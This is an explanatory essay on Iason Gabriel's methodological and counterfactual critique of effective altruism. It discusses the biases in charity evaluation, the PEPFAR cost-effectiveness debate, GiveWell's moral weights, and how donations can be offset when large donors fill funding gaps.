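# Iason Gabriel's methodological critique of effective altruism

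## What did Gabriel argue, and where do the methodological objections fit?

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and take the actions that do the most good. Around 2015, this mostly meant donating a fixed share of one's income to the aid organisations that seemed to achieve the most with it. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), the Oxford political philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted the objections that aid workers, activists and academics had raised and asked how far the movement could answer each one. Gabriel has worked on AI ethics at Google DeepMind since 2017, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*.

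The paper is about global poverty. Gabriel leaves animals out for reasons of space and mentions existential risk only in passing. He was puzzled that so much of the hostility to effective altruism came from people who were also trying to help the world's poorest. He attributed some of it to competition, since effective altruists had publicly asked established charities to prove that their work was effective. He traced the rest to real disagreement about what doing good means and how anyone could measure it.

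### The movement and its tools

Two organisations were central to the movement Gabriel described. GiveWell investigates charities and publishes a short list of those it recommends. The philosopher Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. William MacAskill counted more than 3,500 such pledges in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). Two books published in 2015, Peter Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do* and MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, introduced the movement's ideas to a wider public. Much of what Gabriel attributes to effective altruists comes from those books and from GiveWell's blog.

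Private giving in the United States ran above $200 billion a year, well over the $134.8 billion that governments spent on development aid worldwide in 2013. Yet Americans sent only about $12 billion in 2009 to organisations working in the developing world. MacAskill calculated that a person in a rich country could do about a hundred times more good by spending money on someone in extreme poverty than by spending it on themselves. Gabriel broadly accepts this case for caring where donations go, and thinks that persuading donors to give even slightly more effectively could have a transformative effect.

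Evaluators rank charities by cost-effectiveness, dividing what a programme achieves by what it costs. Comparing programmes against different diseases requires a common unit, and the movement in its early years relied heavily on the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost, either through early death or through time lived in ill health, which is weighted by severity. Dying thirty years early counts as thirty DALYs, and living ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as two. Gabriel quotes the movement's claim that a donor could save a life for as little as $3,340, where saving a life means giving someone sixty years at full health. That is about $56 per healthy year, which an evaluator can compare with the figure for any other health programme.

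The calculation is only as reliable as the evidence that the programme caused the benefit. Effective altruists favoured the randomised controlled trial (RCT), a study that assigns an intervention by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to it. Suppose a charity wants to know whether deworming tablets keep children in school. Researchers randomly choose half of two hundred schools to receive the tablets. If attendance then rises clearly more in those schools than in the others, the tablets are the likely reason, because a good harvest or a new road would on average have helped both groups equally.

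Gabriel describes three tests, taken from MacAskill, that effective altruists use to choose a problem before they evaluate charities. They first look at the problem's scale, using major reports and publications. If it is serious enough, they ask whether it is tractable, and then whether it is neglected, since new money makes more difference where little has been spent before. In Gabriel's account, the test for tractability is whether "proven interventions" exist. On that reading, the demand for proof rules out some causes before any charities are compared, which matters for the objections that follow.

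The movement's advice also relies on the idea of counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened otherwise. A graduate who takes a job at a charity may displace an equally able applicant, in which case the charity does much the same work either way. If the graduate instead goes into finance and donates much of the salary, those gifts probably would not have happened otherwise, because the next applicant for the finance job is unlikely to be so generous. Effective altruists used this reasoning to argue that a well-paid career with large donations is usually better than working for a charity. It also explains why they favor neglected causes.

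Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Gabriel cites an estimate that trade protectionism costs people in the poorest countries around $100 billion a year. A campaign with one chance in ten thousand of preventing a single year of those losses would have an expected value of $10 million, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing. Someone who ranks projects by expected value can therefore prefer a project that is very likely to fail over a programme with a solid record, provided the potential benefit is large enough. This is in tension with a preference for interventions with trial evidence, as Gabriel notices when he says one would expect people interested in expected value to be sensitive to the case for campaigning.

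### The thin version and the thick one

"Effective altruism" can mean a bare principle or a whole outlook, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. In Gabriel's thin version, people should do as much good as they can and devote a sizeable share of whatever they can spare to doing so. This version doesn't define the good, so people with very different moral theories can accept it. Its one methodological commitment is that careful analysis of evidence can yield sound general advice on how individuals can have a positive impact.

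The thick version adds three commitments. It is largely welfarist, judging outcomes by how far they reduce suffering and prevent early death. It is broadly consequentialist, holding that the right action is the one that produces the greatest total welfare. It also takes what MacAskill called a scientific approach to doing good, using tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis and randomisation.

Gabriel criticizes the thick version. He grants that not everyone in the movement holds all of these beliefs, but he thinks they explain many of its judgments and much of what makes it distinctive. In a 2016 series for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher also focuses on the thick version, for a further reason. He considers the thin version close to a platitude, and thinks a movement whose members all meant something different by "good" could end up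 working against one another.

Six philosophers and researchers, two of them on the staff of effective altruist organisations, responded in *Effective altruism* (Halstead, Schubert and colleagues, 2017). They argue that many of the criticisms treat the movement as roughly utilitarianism applied to global poverty, and to health programmes backed by RCTs and DALY estimates, and that it is much broader in its ethics, causes and methods.

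That summary is somewhat blunter than what Gabriel wrote. He qualifies the thick version with "largely" and "broadly", and he reports that GiveWell had already distanced itself from the DALY. Still, his examples come overwhelmingly from global health and development, so the complaint about breadth is partly fair. How well it defends the movement depends on which objection it is meant to answer. If a preference for one kind of evidence leads donors to overlook projects that would do more good, they are failing by the thin version's standards too. The objection that evaluators give no weight to people's autonomy for its own sake, however, is a problem only for those who think autonomy is part of the good.

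### Three questions

Gabriel arranges the objections under three questions. The first is whether effective altruism is unjust. The thick version gives no intrinsic weight to equality, the urgent claims of the worst-off, or rights, so it can endorse a project that passes over the poorest or harms a few people to benefit many.

He then asks whether the movement is blind, and the methodological objections fall under this question. They concern how evaluators measure impact, what evidence they admit, and how they compare issues. Observational bias means favouring causes where good evidence already exists or is easy to get. Quantification bias means leaving out benefits that the chosen measure does not capture. Instrumental bias means judging projects by their measured results while neglecting politics, participation and accountability. Even an evaluator with good values and correct calculations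 could have these biases and recommend the wrong charity.

The last question, whether effective altruism is effective, covers two objections. The first concerns systemic change. Critics say that the language of charity hides the political causes of poverty, and that a movement that changes its priorities with the evidence will lack the persistence of the abolitionists or civil rights campaigners. The second concerns counterfactuals. If a large foundation would fill the gap when a small donor stopped giving, the donor is achieving something different from what they suppose.

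Gabriel separates the counterfactual argument from the methodological objections, with good reason, although both find fault with how effective altruists estimate impact. The charge of blindness casts doubt on whether GiveWell has picked the right charities. The counterfactual argument concerns what one person's donation adds to a charity that works, so it applies even if every pick is right, and better measures of hope or autonomy would not answer it.

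A bias in method may make the counterfactual problem worse, though it is not the source. Gabriel observes that the recommended charities can absorb only so much money before their results decline, which is part of why large donors can fund whatever small donors leave. Accepting a wider range of evidence might lengthen the list of good places to give, which he suggests could ease this limit.

### From the draft to the published paper

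Some discussions of Gabriel use labels from a 2015 draft, "What's Wrong with Effective Altruism?", that do not appear in the published article. In it, he called the three methodological charges materialism, individualism and instrumentalism. Danaher worked from that draft and noted that the final version merged two of the charges. The old names correspond to the new ones as follows:

| Charge in the draft | What it covered | Name in the published paper |
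|---|---|---|
| Materialism | A preference for hard evidence, above all from RCTs | Observational bias |
| Materialism | Reliance on a narrow measure such as the DALY | Quantification bias |
| Individualism | Neglect of goods that belong to a community | Quantification bias |
| Instrumentalism | Attention to outcomes at the expense of procedures | Instrumental bias |

The label "materialism" had combined two complaints, one about which evidence counts and one about which benefits count. The published paper separates them, which is an improvement because a charity evaluator could correct one fault without correcting the other.

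Gabriel's objection about individualism changed between the draft and the published paper. In the draft, as Danaher presents it, the objection was partly that effective altruists hold the wrong values, because they are so firmly welfarist that they see communities only as means of improving individual lives. In the published paper, Gabriel allows that effective altruists value things besides subjective well-being in principle, but reports the complaint that their metrics ensure nothing else counts in practice. The thought experiment that had illustrated individualism, a choice between two national plans against HIV, now appears under quantification bias. The change makes the objection less radical but easier to accept, since an effective altruist can concede it and fix the metrics without giving up a moral theory.

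The draft had nine objections, three under each heading. One under the third heading was about motivation, and Danaher reports it as the charge that effective altruists put too much faith in reason as a way to change people's behavior. The published paper has no separate objection about motivation, though its discussion of charity and systemic change still includes some psychology. Both versions discuss counterfactuals under the third heading.

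### Gabriel's verdict

Despite his objections, Gabriel calls effective altruism "worthy of our support" and thinks effective altruists can fix much of what critics complain about. He thanks MacAskill and Ord for their comments. On justice, he proposes that effective altruists tailor their advice to the donor's own values, so that egalitarians and utilitarians would get different rankings. On method, he wants them to accept more kinds of evidence, help charities gather it, and develop public standards for judging advocacy. He warns that some of these responses would require significant changes to how the movement works.

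He is less comfortable with the third question, which he says has no easy answers. Effective altruists must either lower their estimates of what an individual donation to the top charities achieves or find new high-impact projects that can absorb much more money.

It is harder to say how many of the objections Gabriel himself holds. Danaher finished the draft with no idea whether Gabriel supported the movement. Halstead and colleagues, who published a reply in 2017, were fairly sure he endorsed the objections about counterfactuals and systemic change and less sure about the rest, according to a comment one of them wrote on their paper. Gabriel's Boston Review piece, *Response to Effective Altruism*, provides a little outside evidence of his view on justice, because it ran with the warning in its subtitle that a focus on the greatest gain "may lead to systematic neglect".

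The wording of the 2017 paper supports the authors' guess. Gabriel argues about counterfactuals in his own voice and calls the result a finding. In the part on method, he often reports what "critics argue" or "critics note", and says that the movement is "vulnerable to the charge" of bias, which is weaker than saying that it is biased. But he goes on to write of the "force" of these objections and of a significant opportunity "to further eliminate bias", which implies that some bias exists. He most likely thought that the methodological charges were partly true of the movement at the time and that the problems could be fixed.

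## Does the demand for measurable evidence lead effective altruists astray?

### Observational bias

Gabriel grants that it makes sense to start with fields like public health, where good information lets evaluators tell a very good programme from a very bad one. But he thinks evaluators who have immersed themselves in one field may keep putting off the others and get used to a standard of proof that those fields cannot meet.

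The standard Gabriel has in mind is the randomized controlled trial (RCT). Researchers usually need to divide hundreds or thousands of people or villages at random to learn much from one. A campaign to change a national law happens in one country, with no comparison group, and may take twenty years to succeed. Gabriel thinks only a small number of aid activities can meet this standard. He also points out that all but one of the charities then at the top of GiveWell's and Giving What We Can's lists treated neglected tropical diseases, a field with many trials.

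Biased evaluators would produce that pattern, but it would also arise if cheap treatments for common diseases really were the best thing a donor could buy. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to find good projects that evaluators passed over because nobody could run a trial on them. Gabriel suggests campaigning as a possible example but does not name a particular campaign that GiveWell should have recommended.

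His worry about how donors read a verdict is more convincing. If an evaluator reports that a campaign is "unproven", many donors will take this to mean that it doesn't work, and the campaigners will lose money and reputation even though the evaluator's test could never have been applied to their work. In his IEET series, Danaher reports that Gabriel's draft proposed "unprovable" instead. That goes too far the other way, because there are other kinds of evidence. Gabriel himself mentions that Open Philanthropy, an effective altruist research group and funder, used natural experiments to conclude that campaigning for prison reform in the United States was cost-effective. In a natural experiment, events create the comparison that researchers would otherwise have to set up.

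In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, the political theorist Lechterman (2020) makes the stronger charge that the movement confuses rigour with statistical certainty. The reply from Halstead and colleagues about the movement's breadth has some force here, since funders in the movement support work on AI safety, which no trial could validate. So the charge fits GiveWell's recommendations better than the movement as a whole. Lechterman also doubts that considering advocacy as well would solve the problem. He expects evaluators who carry their habits into politics to favour superficial policy reforms over deeper changes to institutions. They can check within a few years whether a campaign to amend one regulation succeeded, but may not be able to check so soon whether an effort to build a competent health ministry has worked.

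### Quantification bias

Better evidence would not eliminate quantification bias, which Gabriel illustrates with a case he calls Medicine. A donor must choose between two national plans against HIV. One spends everything on condoms, and the other spends 90% on condoms and 10% on antiretrovirals, the drugs that keep people with HIV alive. By assumption, condoms reduce the disease's harm far more per dollar.

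Gabriel gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the budget is $1 million, and averting a DALY costs $20 with condoms and $200 with antiretrovirals.

| Plan | DALYs averted by condoms | DALYs averted by antiretrovirals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All condoms | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 90% condoms, 10% antiretrovirals | 45,000 | 500 | 45,500 |

The mixed plan gives up 4,500 years of healthy life. Yet Gabriel says that most governments and populations affected by HIV have rejected strategies that leave people with the disease untreated. One reason he gives is the value of hope, which the DALY does not measure. It may be better to live in a society where people can expect treatment if they fall ill, even if fewer people stay healthy overall. Hope makes people feel better about their lives, and it may help them tackle problems they would otherwise give up on.

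The mixed plan is better only if hope and any other omitted goods are worth at least 4,500 healthy years. The hope of treatment reaches everyone in the country, including people who never catch HIV, so in a country of one million people this comes to about a day and a half of healthy life per person. However expensive the drugs are, moving a tenth of the budget away from condoms loses at most a tenth of the health gain, provided every dollar spent on condoms does the same amount of good. If the final $100,000 of condoms would reach few new people, the loss is smaller.

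Medicine shows that one calculation left out a term, but it does not refute cost-effectiveness analysis. A donor can use the same calculation to work out how large the missing term would have to be to change the result. A donor who counts hope as a benefit of treatment must also look for missing benefits of prevention, since people who avoid infection are spared fear and stigma as well as illness.

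One of Halstead's co-authors makes a similar point in a comment on their reply. He writes that if the objection works, it does so on straightforward consequentialist grounds, because it shows that the DALY is the wrong measure of welfare. He also rejects Gabriel's suggestion that the problem is partly due to "iteration effects", which appear when a programme is repeated or scaled up. If DALYs leave out hope, they do so even when used to assess a single decision. He is right about the measure, but scale may still affect how much hope there is. A national promise of treatment might reassure millions, while a single clinic that treats fifty patients gives little reassurance to anyone else.

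Gabriel mentions another argument for the mixed plan, which is harder for an evaluator to accommodate. People who already have HIV are worse off than people who have some chance of catching it, so they may deserve a chance of treatment. An evaluator could reflect this claim about who should benefit by giving extra weight to benefits for the sick, but would then no longer be simply adding up healthy years.

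Gabriel also describes the DALY as an indirect measure of subjective well-being that draws on the reports of people living with disease, but this is doubtful. A worked example in GiveWell's *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (2025) uses the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's disability weight for "severe motor impairment", which is about 0.4. The institute defines the condition as being unable to move around without help, lift or hold objects, get dressed or sit upright. The definition does not cover how people with the condition feel about their lives. The institute's weights come mainly from surveys of the general public, who read pairs of short descriptions like this one and judge which person is healthier. The DALY is therefore closer to a measure of lost health than of lost happiness. This somewhat strengthens Gabriel's objection, because even a committed welfarist has reason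 to think that the measure leaves out part of welfare.

### The advice against treating HIV in Africa

Gabriel's cases are hypothetical. Some effective altruists who discussed his draft online objected to this and asked for a real bad decision that the alleged blindness had caused. The history of HIV treatment in Africa is a fairly good candidate, but the advice came from health economists, mostly before effective altruism had taken shape, so the case tests the method more than the movement.

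In 2003, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion for PEPFAR, a programme to pay for antiretrovirals for two million people in Africa and the Caribbean. The economist Justin Sandefur describes the expert reaction in Asterisk's *PEPFAR and the Costs of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. A 2002 review in *The Lancet* had found that safer blood transfusions and condoms could gain a disability-adjusted life year (DALY) for $1, while antiretrovirals cost several hundred dollars per DALY. The economist Emily Oster wrote in 2005 that the same money would save more lives if governments spent it on prevention. In 2006, a World Bank volume ranked antiretroviral treatment 45th out of 60 health interventions.

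PEPFAR went ahead and, according to an Institute of Medicine evaluation, saved millions of lives. Sandefur thinks the economists made analytical mistakes, but only some of these mistakes resemble the biases Gabriel describes.

Part of the problem was poor evidence for the alternative. Oster had estimated that treating other sexually transmitted infections could prevent HIV for about $3.67 per year of life. Her estimate relied on an RCT in Mwanza, Tanzania, in which better treatment of those infections reduced new HIV cases by 40%. In a later review of nine such trials, only the one in Mwanza had succeeded. Some of the disappointing results had already been published when Oster wrote. She discounted a Ugandan trial that found no effect, and did not mention three others, of which two found no effect and one was inconclusive. Mead Over, an economist who also favoured prevention, suspected that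 such trials understated the benefit, because researchers had an ethical duty to give the comparison groups basic prevention advice too.

Oster's mistake differs slightly from the one Gabriel warns about. She did rely on an RCT, but a more careful reading of all the trials would have made her less confident. Still, doctors who had worked in Uganda and Haiti could already report that antiretrovirals were feasible in very poor places and brought dying patients back to health. An evaluator who gives most weight to trials of prevention could easily undervalue such testimony.

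The economists also didn't know that antiretrovirals greatly reduce the risk of a person with HIV infecting their partner, which researchers established later. In the HPTN 052 trial, researchers recruited 1,763 people with HIV whose partners did not have it. They randomly assigned about half to start antiretrovirals at once and the rest to wait until their immune systems had weakened or they developed an AIDS-related illness. When a partner became infected, the researchers compared the two people's viruses to check whether the infection had come from the patient. *Antiretroviral Therapy for the Prevention of HIV-1 Transmission* (Fleming, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) reported 43 infections linked to the patient in the group that waited and 3 in the group that started early, a 93% reduction in risk. None of the linked infections occurred while treatment was stably suppressing the patient's virus.

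Treatment therefore also prevented infections, and the early estimates had counted only part of its benefit. DALYs can represent a prevented infection, so the estimates fell short because nobody had yet measured this effect, not because of the unit. An RCT settled the matter, which makes the episode hard to use as an argument against trials in general.

However, trial results may not carry over to ordinary clinics. An observational study of couples in Uganda, *Lack of Effectiveness of Antiretroviral Therapy in Preventing HIV Infection*, found no reduction in HIV transmission with treatment. Most patients on antiretrovirals had been taking them for more than two years before the study began. In couples where transmission occurred, the partner who already had HIV tended to have more virus in their blood. This suggests the benefit depends on how well a programme keeps the virus suppressed, although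 in this study the difference in virus levels did not directly result in fewer infections among treated couples.

Drug prices also fell. Treating one patient for a year cost about $20,000 in 1997, as little as $300 by 2003 and $150 by 2006. Analysts who treat today's price as fixed will undervalue a programme whose purchases help to lower it. In the Medicine example, suppose that cheaper drugs and prevented infections together cut the cost of averting a DALY with antiretrovirals from $200 to $50. The mixed plan would then give up 3,000 healthy years instead of 4,500. However, not much of the real fall in prices can be credited to PEPFAR, since by Sandefur's account activism and generic manufacturers brought about most of it before the programme started.

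Finally, Sandefur points out that the economists assumed money for antiretrovirals would come out of other health programmes, but $10 billion of the $15 billion was new. Much of the money might not otherwise have been spent on health.

Several of his colleagues disagreed in the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa's AIDS Epidemic "Analytically Wrong"?*. They note that the other $5 billion did come at the expense of other aid, and that nobody can be sure only HIV treatment would have persuaded Congress to spend more. Malaria prevention and childhood vaccines were also feasible and effective. Analysts can also model possible price changes, and should do so for every option, since the price of hepatitis C treatment has similarly fallen by 90%. In their view, the people who chose PEPFAR "got lucky". They consider cost-effectiveness analysis necessary but not sufficient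 for such decisions.

Their reply is persuasive about what to do next time. A good result does not show that the decision was sound, and people remember PEPFAR because it worked. To judge the method fairly, one would also need to know how often it steered money away from large programmes that would have failed. Still, the case gives the forum critics much of what they asked for. Competent people used the standard tools and gave advice that now looks badly wrong, largely because they treated uncertain or changeable quantities as known.

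Some of the same figures later shaped effective altruism. The 2006 volume that ranked antiretrovirals 45th was part of the Disease Control Priorities project. Founders Pledge's *How we think about charity evaluation* cites that project's data as good evidence that some ways of improving health are dramatically more effective than others. That general claim could hold even if many individual estimates were wrong, but donors should be wary of using the data to rank them exactly.

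GiveWell (2025) explained that it had not focused on HIV because the US government was already spending $5 to $6 billion a year on it. After the government cut foreign aid in 2025, GiveWell began looking for gaps to fill. By the end of the year, according to GiveWell (2025), its staff still lacked a clear picture of which places and groups had lost services, so they found it difficult to estimate how much good new funding would do. This is the most plausible form of observational bias, and it can occur even if nobody is prejudiced in favour of trials. A clinic that has lost its funding may also have lost the people who kept its records, so the places in greatest need could be the hardest to assess.

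### Instrumental bias

Gabriel illustrates instrumental bias with a case called Participation. Some villagers need a water and sanitation system to protect them from parasites. A donor can pay contractors who have built such systems well before, or pay for a project in which the villagers help to design and build their own. The villagers' system will work less well, so an evaluator who inspects both on the day they open will prefer the contractors' system.

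Gabriel gives two reasons to favor the villagers' project. It may have better results in the long run, because people take care of what they value and can reuse their new skills. It may also be good in itself for people to choose and pursue their community's path.

An evaluator can capture the long-run results by measuring later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the contractors' system averts 100 DALYs a year but breaks down after five years, while the villagers' system averts 80 a year and lasts for ten. The villagers' system then averts 800 DALYs and the contractors' system averts 500. Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis now favours participation, even though the evaluator's values haven't changed.

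Danaher's reply on behalf of effective altruists concerns the same sort of benefit. MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* opens with the PlayPump, a children's roundabout that was supposed to pump water as it turned. It failed partly because, as MacAskill stresses, hardly anyone had consulted the villagers who were to use it. The example shows that effective altruists notice when a lack of consultation ruins a project. Danaher allows that MacAskill may object to the lack of consultation only because it led to a bad pump. If so, the example answers only half of Gabriel's point, because it doesn't show whether MacAskill would object to a pump that worked perfectly but that nobody had asked for.

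Gabriel's larger worry about democracy is that private donors, unlike elected politicians, do not have to justify their policies to the people affected. He accepts that a popular vote would be a poor way to identify the most effective charities. But when foreign donors pay for public services, they may weaken a government's ability to provide them, and Gabriel cites evidence that the worst-off then suffer most.

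Lechterman explains how this could happen. If a charity provides free health care, citizens have less reason to demand it from their government, and the government has less reason to build a tax system that could pay for it. The charity may also hire skilled staff away from public agencies. A trial that compares villages with and without bed nets would not detect these effects, since a weaker health ministry would affect both groups of villages.

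Lechterman thinks GiveWell has recognised the risk without taking it seriously. In its 2016 review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, GiveWell wrote that it had "little sense of how important a concern this is" about whether donations displaced government health spending. That is a real omission, but Lechterman's mechanism does not show how large the effect is. A few dollars' worth of nets may have little influence on a country's tax system, and if so, avoiding that influence is a weak reason to forgo saving a child's life.

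Lechterman's article also exposes a conflict between two of Gabriel's concerns. The natural remedy for observational bias is to fund more political advocacy, but Lechterman points out that when rich people put more money into politics, they can drown out those with less. A movement that took Gabriel's advice about campaigning could become less accountable to the people it wants to help.

### How GiveWell evaluates charities now

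GiveWell still relies heavily on numbers. In guidance updated in September 2026, it calls cost-effectiveness analysis the most important input into its grant recommendations. It compares each programme with the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day. Since May 2026, it has generally looked for programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar as these cash transfers.

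GiveWell also calls its estimates "extremely rough" and gives considerable weight to other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when the estimates for two programmes are close. This caution is justified, because recent research led GiveWell to conclude that the main cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. A correction of that size would lift a programme from twice the benchmark, well below the current bar, to six or eight times the benchmark.

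To compare different benefits, GiveWell assigns them "moral weights". Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1, and preventing a death counts as roughly 100, depending on the person's age. Preventing a year lived with disability counts as 2.3, multiplied by the severity of the condition. In GiveWell's simplified example, saving 100 lives is worth 10,000 units, and sparing 100 people from severe motor impairment for thirty years is worth 0.4 × 100 × 30 × 2.3, or 2,760. These weights cover more than a DALY does because they include income, but GiveWell acknowledges that they leave out autonomy, so Gabriel's complaint about autonomy still applies. GiveWell is exploring how to include autonomy, subjective well-being and mental health as it considers programmes such as contraception, where they may matter more.

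The weights also draw partly on the views of people in poverty. In 2018 and 2019, the research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 people on low incomes in Ghana and Kenya, and found that they valued preventing deaths, relative to raising incomes, more than GiveWell's staff did. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, adopting the respondents' answers in full would have changed GiveWell's charity rankings substantially. But the answers were hard to convert into weights. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that many people resisted putting a price on life, and that a substantial share chose to save a life no matter how many people would receive cash instead. GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025.

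IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that this work may make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations. That may be true, but private foundations are generally not very democratic. GiveWell was free to use the respondents' answers as it saw fit, and respondents cannot overrule a grant or replace the people who make it. The survey is a good response to the charge that evaluators ignore what recipients want, but it does little to make GiveWell accountable to them.

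GiveWell has now at least partly met several of Gabriel's requests. It is frank about the limits of its estimates. Donors can also enter their own moral weights into an online tool and see how the results change, which is close to his proposal for advice that reflects the donor's values. GiveWell (2026) describes a long-term shift from mainly evaluating existing programmes towards generating new evidence. Gabriel's draft also recommended the Multidimensional Poverty Index as an alternative to measures of welfare, and another evaluator has taken up this suggestion. The Life You Can Save's *How we evaluate charities* describes a 2025 framework based on the index's three dimensions of health, education and living standards.

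GiveWell's top recommendations have changed least on advocacy. The cost-effectiveness models for its Top Charities cover malaria drugs, bed nets, vitamin A supplements and cash incentives for infant vaccination, all of which go to individuals whom researchers can count. Those four models contain little resembling the public standards for advocacy that Gabriel wanted.

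## How much difference does one donation make when others would have given?

Even if GiveWell has picked the right charities and measured their benefits correctly, donors may overestimate what their gifts achieve, because other donors might have funded the same work. Effective altruists already reason this way about careers, and Gabriel extends the reasoning to donations.

Gabriel begins by arguing that the recommended charities could use little extra money well. A charity that hands out bed nets needs skilled staff, political support and a way of finding the right villages, and money can't secure these quickly. In December 2014, GiveWell estimated that GiveDirectly, the top charity with the most room to grow, could absorb another $25–30 million over the coming year. The following March, the foundation Good Ventures gave it $25 million, which covered most of that amount.

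Good Ventures had billions of dollars to spend and paid attention to the same recommendations as small donors. Gabriel thinks it "very likely" that if small donors gave less, at least one large donor would make up the difference. In that case, the villagers would get their nets either way, and a small donor's gift would mostly leave a large foundation with more money.

### Why large donors hold back

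Gabriel considers three possible reasons why large donors, if they are willing to fill the gap, haven't already done so. They may have better uses for large sums, such as founding organisations for neglected problems. They may worry that a charity with one funder tends to answer only to that funder and may collapse if the funder's fortunes or interests change. Or they may be protecting the movement. If Good Ventures paid for everything on GiveWell's list, the next-best option for ordinary donors would look much more expensive, and effective altruists would find it harder to recruit people with the promise of saving a life cheaply.

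Gabriel thinks none of this suggests that large donors would do nothing if small donations fell. He argues that many of them have more money than they can use, and that ignoring a cheap way to prevent deaths would go against their principles.

That seems too quick. A foundation that worries about a charity depending on it has a reason to replace only part of any lost money, because replacing all of it would create the dependence it wants to avoid. The first reason is also a problem for Gabriel, since a foundation with excellent uses for large sums will do a lot of good with whatever money small donors free up. He does note some evidence against that reason. GiveWell's co-founder Elie Hassenfeld said in 2015 that GiveWell had not yet found large-scale opportunities that beat its top charities.

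Gabriel's premise about limited room for funding may also be out of date. Since the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, large donors are less likely to fill every funding gap.

Gabriel accepts that small donors may also be supporting a social movement, which could eventually change how much people give and so achieve more than any foundation can. But he points out that nobody can test this as rigorously as effective altruists like to test charities, so they too seem to be "acting on faith to some extent". This is a fair charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that the hope is unreasonable, and Gabriel doesn't say it is.

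### Splitting the bill

When two donors are each willing to fund the same project, each does best by waiting for the other, because the one who waits keeps the money and the project still goes ahead. GiveWell and Good Ventures tried to avoid this problem with a policy they called "splitting". Gabriel discussed it in a 2016 guest post for IEET, after his paper appeared online but before it was printed.

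Under splitting, GiveWell and Good Ventures announced each year how much the top charities needed and what share they would provide. They also promised not to give more that year, even if the charities fell short. Suppose a charity needs $10 million and the foundation commits to $5 million. If the foundation gives no more than that and nobody else would cover the gap, a small donor's $100 adds $100 to the budget. Gabriel agrees that splitting gives other donors a reason to contribute and gives charities more varied sources of income.

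Gabriel objected that Good Ventures could commit only itself to holding back, so another large donor might still fill the gap. His second objection was about fairness. If every large donor holds back, small donors do make a difference, but only because people with far more money have declined to give. He asks why college students should have to cover the shortfall when others could do so "at little or no personal cost".

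His complaint about fairness is reasonable to make to a billionaire, but it gives the student no reason to stop donating, because children still need nets regardless of who should have paid for them. The complaint also depends on the foundation keeping the money. If Good Ventures gives the other $5 million to another equally good project, it has still paid its share.

*Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging*, a 2016 blog post, points out a further weakness of splitting if an unmet need carries over into the next year. "Funging" is slang for one donor's money replacing another's. Suppose small donors give $1 million less than expected and the charity still needs that money a year later. The new gap is $11 million instead of $10 million, so a foundation that always covers half will pay $5.5 million instead of $5 million, replacing half of the missing money a year late. The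 delay still matters because a net that arrives next year can't prevent malaria this year.

### The hidden zero

Budolfson and Spears (2019), in *The hidden zero problem*, put the difficulty into a formula. The good that a donated dollar does through a charity is a product of three factors:

good per dollar donated = (good per unit of activity) × (activity per budget dollar) × (budget dollars per dollar donated)

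Suppose that delivering one bed net does 50 units of good and costs $5. Each dollar in the charity's budget then pays for a fifth of a net and does 10 units of good. An evaluator can estimate both figures by studying nets and their costs. The last factor, how much the budget grows for each dollar donated, depends on how other donors behave, and it is easy to assume without checking that it equals one.

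One donation could make no difference. Budolfson and Spears give the example of billionaires who top up a charity's budget to a target set in advance. If the target is $10 million and small donors have given $3 million, the billionaires give $7 million. If a small donor gives another $1,000, the billionaires give $1,000 less and the budget stays the same. The product is then zero, however high the first two factors are.

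Budolfson and Spears ask only what an individual's donation can be expected to achieve. They stress that they are not arguing that top-rated charities should close or do something else. Donors can rarely be certain of the last factor, because they usually don't know what a billionaire has decided.

A donor in that position has to estimate the last factor. If there is an 80% chance that a foundation will offset the whole gift and a 20% chance that it won't react, the factor's expected value is 0.2.

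### What happens to the freed money

The formula counts only the good done through the charity that receives the gift. Effective altruists reply to Gabriel that when a billionaire gives $1,000 less to that charity, the money will pay for something else.

Suppose the charity does 10 units of good per budget dollar, and 20 cents of each donated dollar adds to its budget. Those 20 cents do 2 units of good. The other 80 cents stay with the foundation. If it spends them on a project that does 8 units per dollar, they add 6.4, and the donor's dollar does 8.4 units in total. If the foundation never spends them, the total is 2.

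In his IEET post, Gabriel anticipates and rejects this reply. He says that proven, high-impact projects are rare, and that foundations often struggle to spend what they have and may never spend the extra money. But this fits poorly with his complaint about observational bias. If evaluators are overlooking excellent projects because nobody can run a trial on them, a foundation with its own researchers has good projects to fund.

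The answer depends largely on how the foundation decides what to fund. Suppose it is determined to give away $100 million this year. It can find $60 million worth of projects that do 10 units of good per dollar, and plenty more that do 8, so it spends $60 million on the first group and $40 million on the second. If small donors pay for $1 million of the best projects, the foundation moves $1 million to the second group. The donors' gifts therefore add 8 units of good per dollar, slightly less than the 10 they expected, which gives them little reason to stop giving.

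Now suppose the foundation refuses to fund anything that does less than 10. It spends $60 million and keeps the rest, and a gift to one of its chosen projects only adds to its savings. A foundation may also hold money back because it expects to find better projects later. The freed money may then do good eventually, but the donor has to trust the foundation's forecast.

Small donors can avoid some of this uncertainty by looking for projects that large donors are unlikely to fund. A foundation may spend more on assessing a $500 grant than the grant is worth, while someone who knows the applicant well can decide in an afternoon. For such projects, the last factor in the formula is close to one. But the donor takes on more risk that the project is poor, since no evaluator has checked it.

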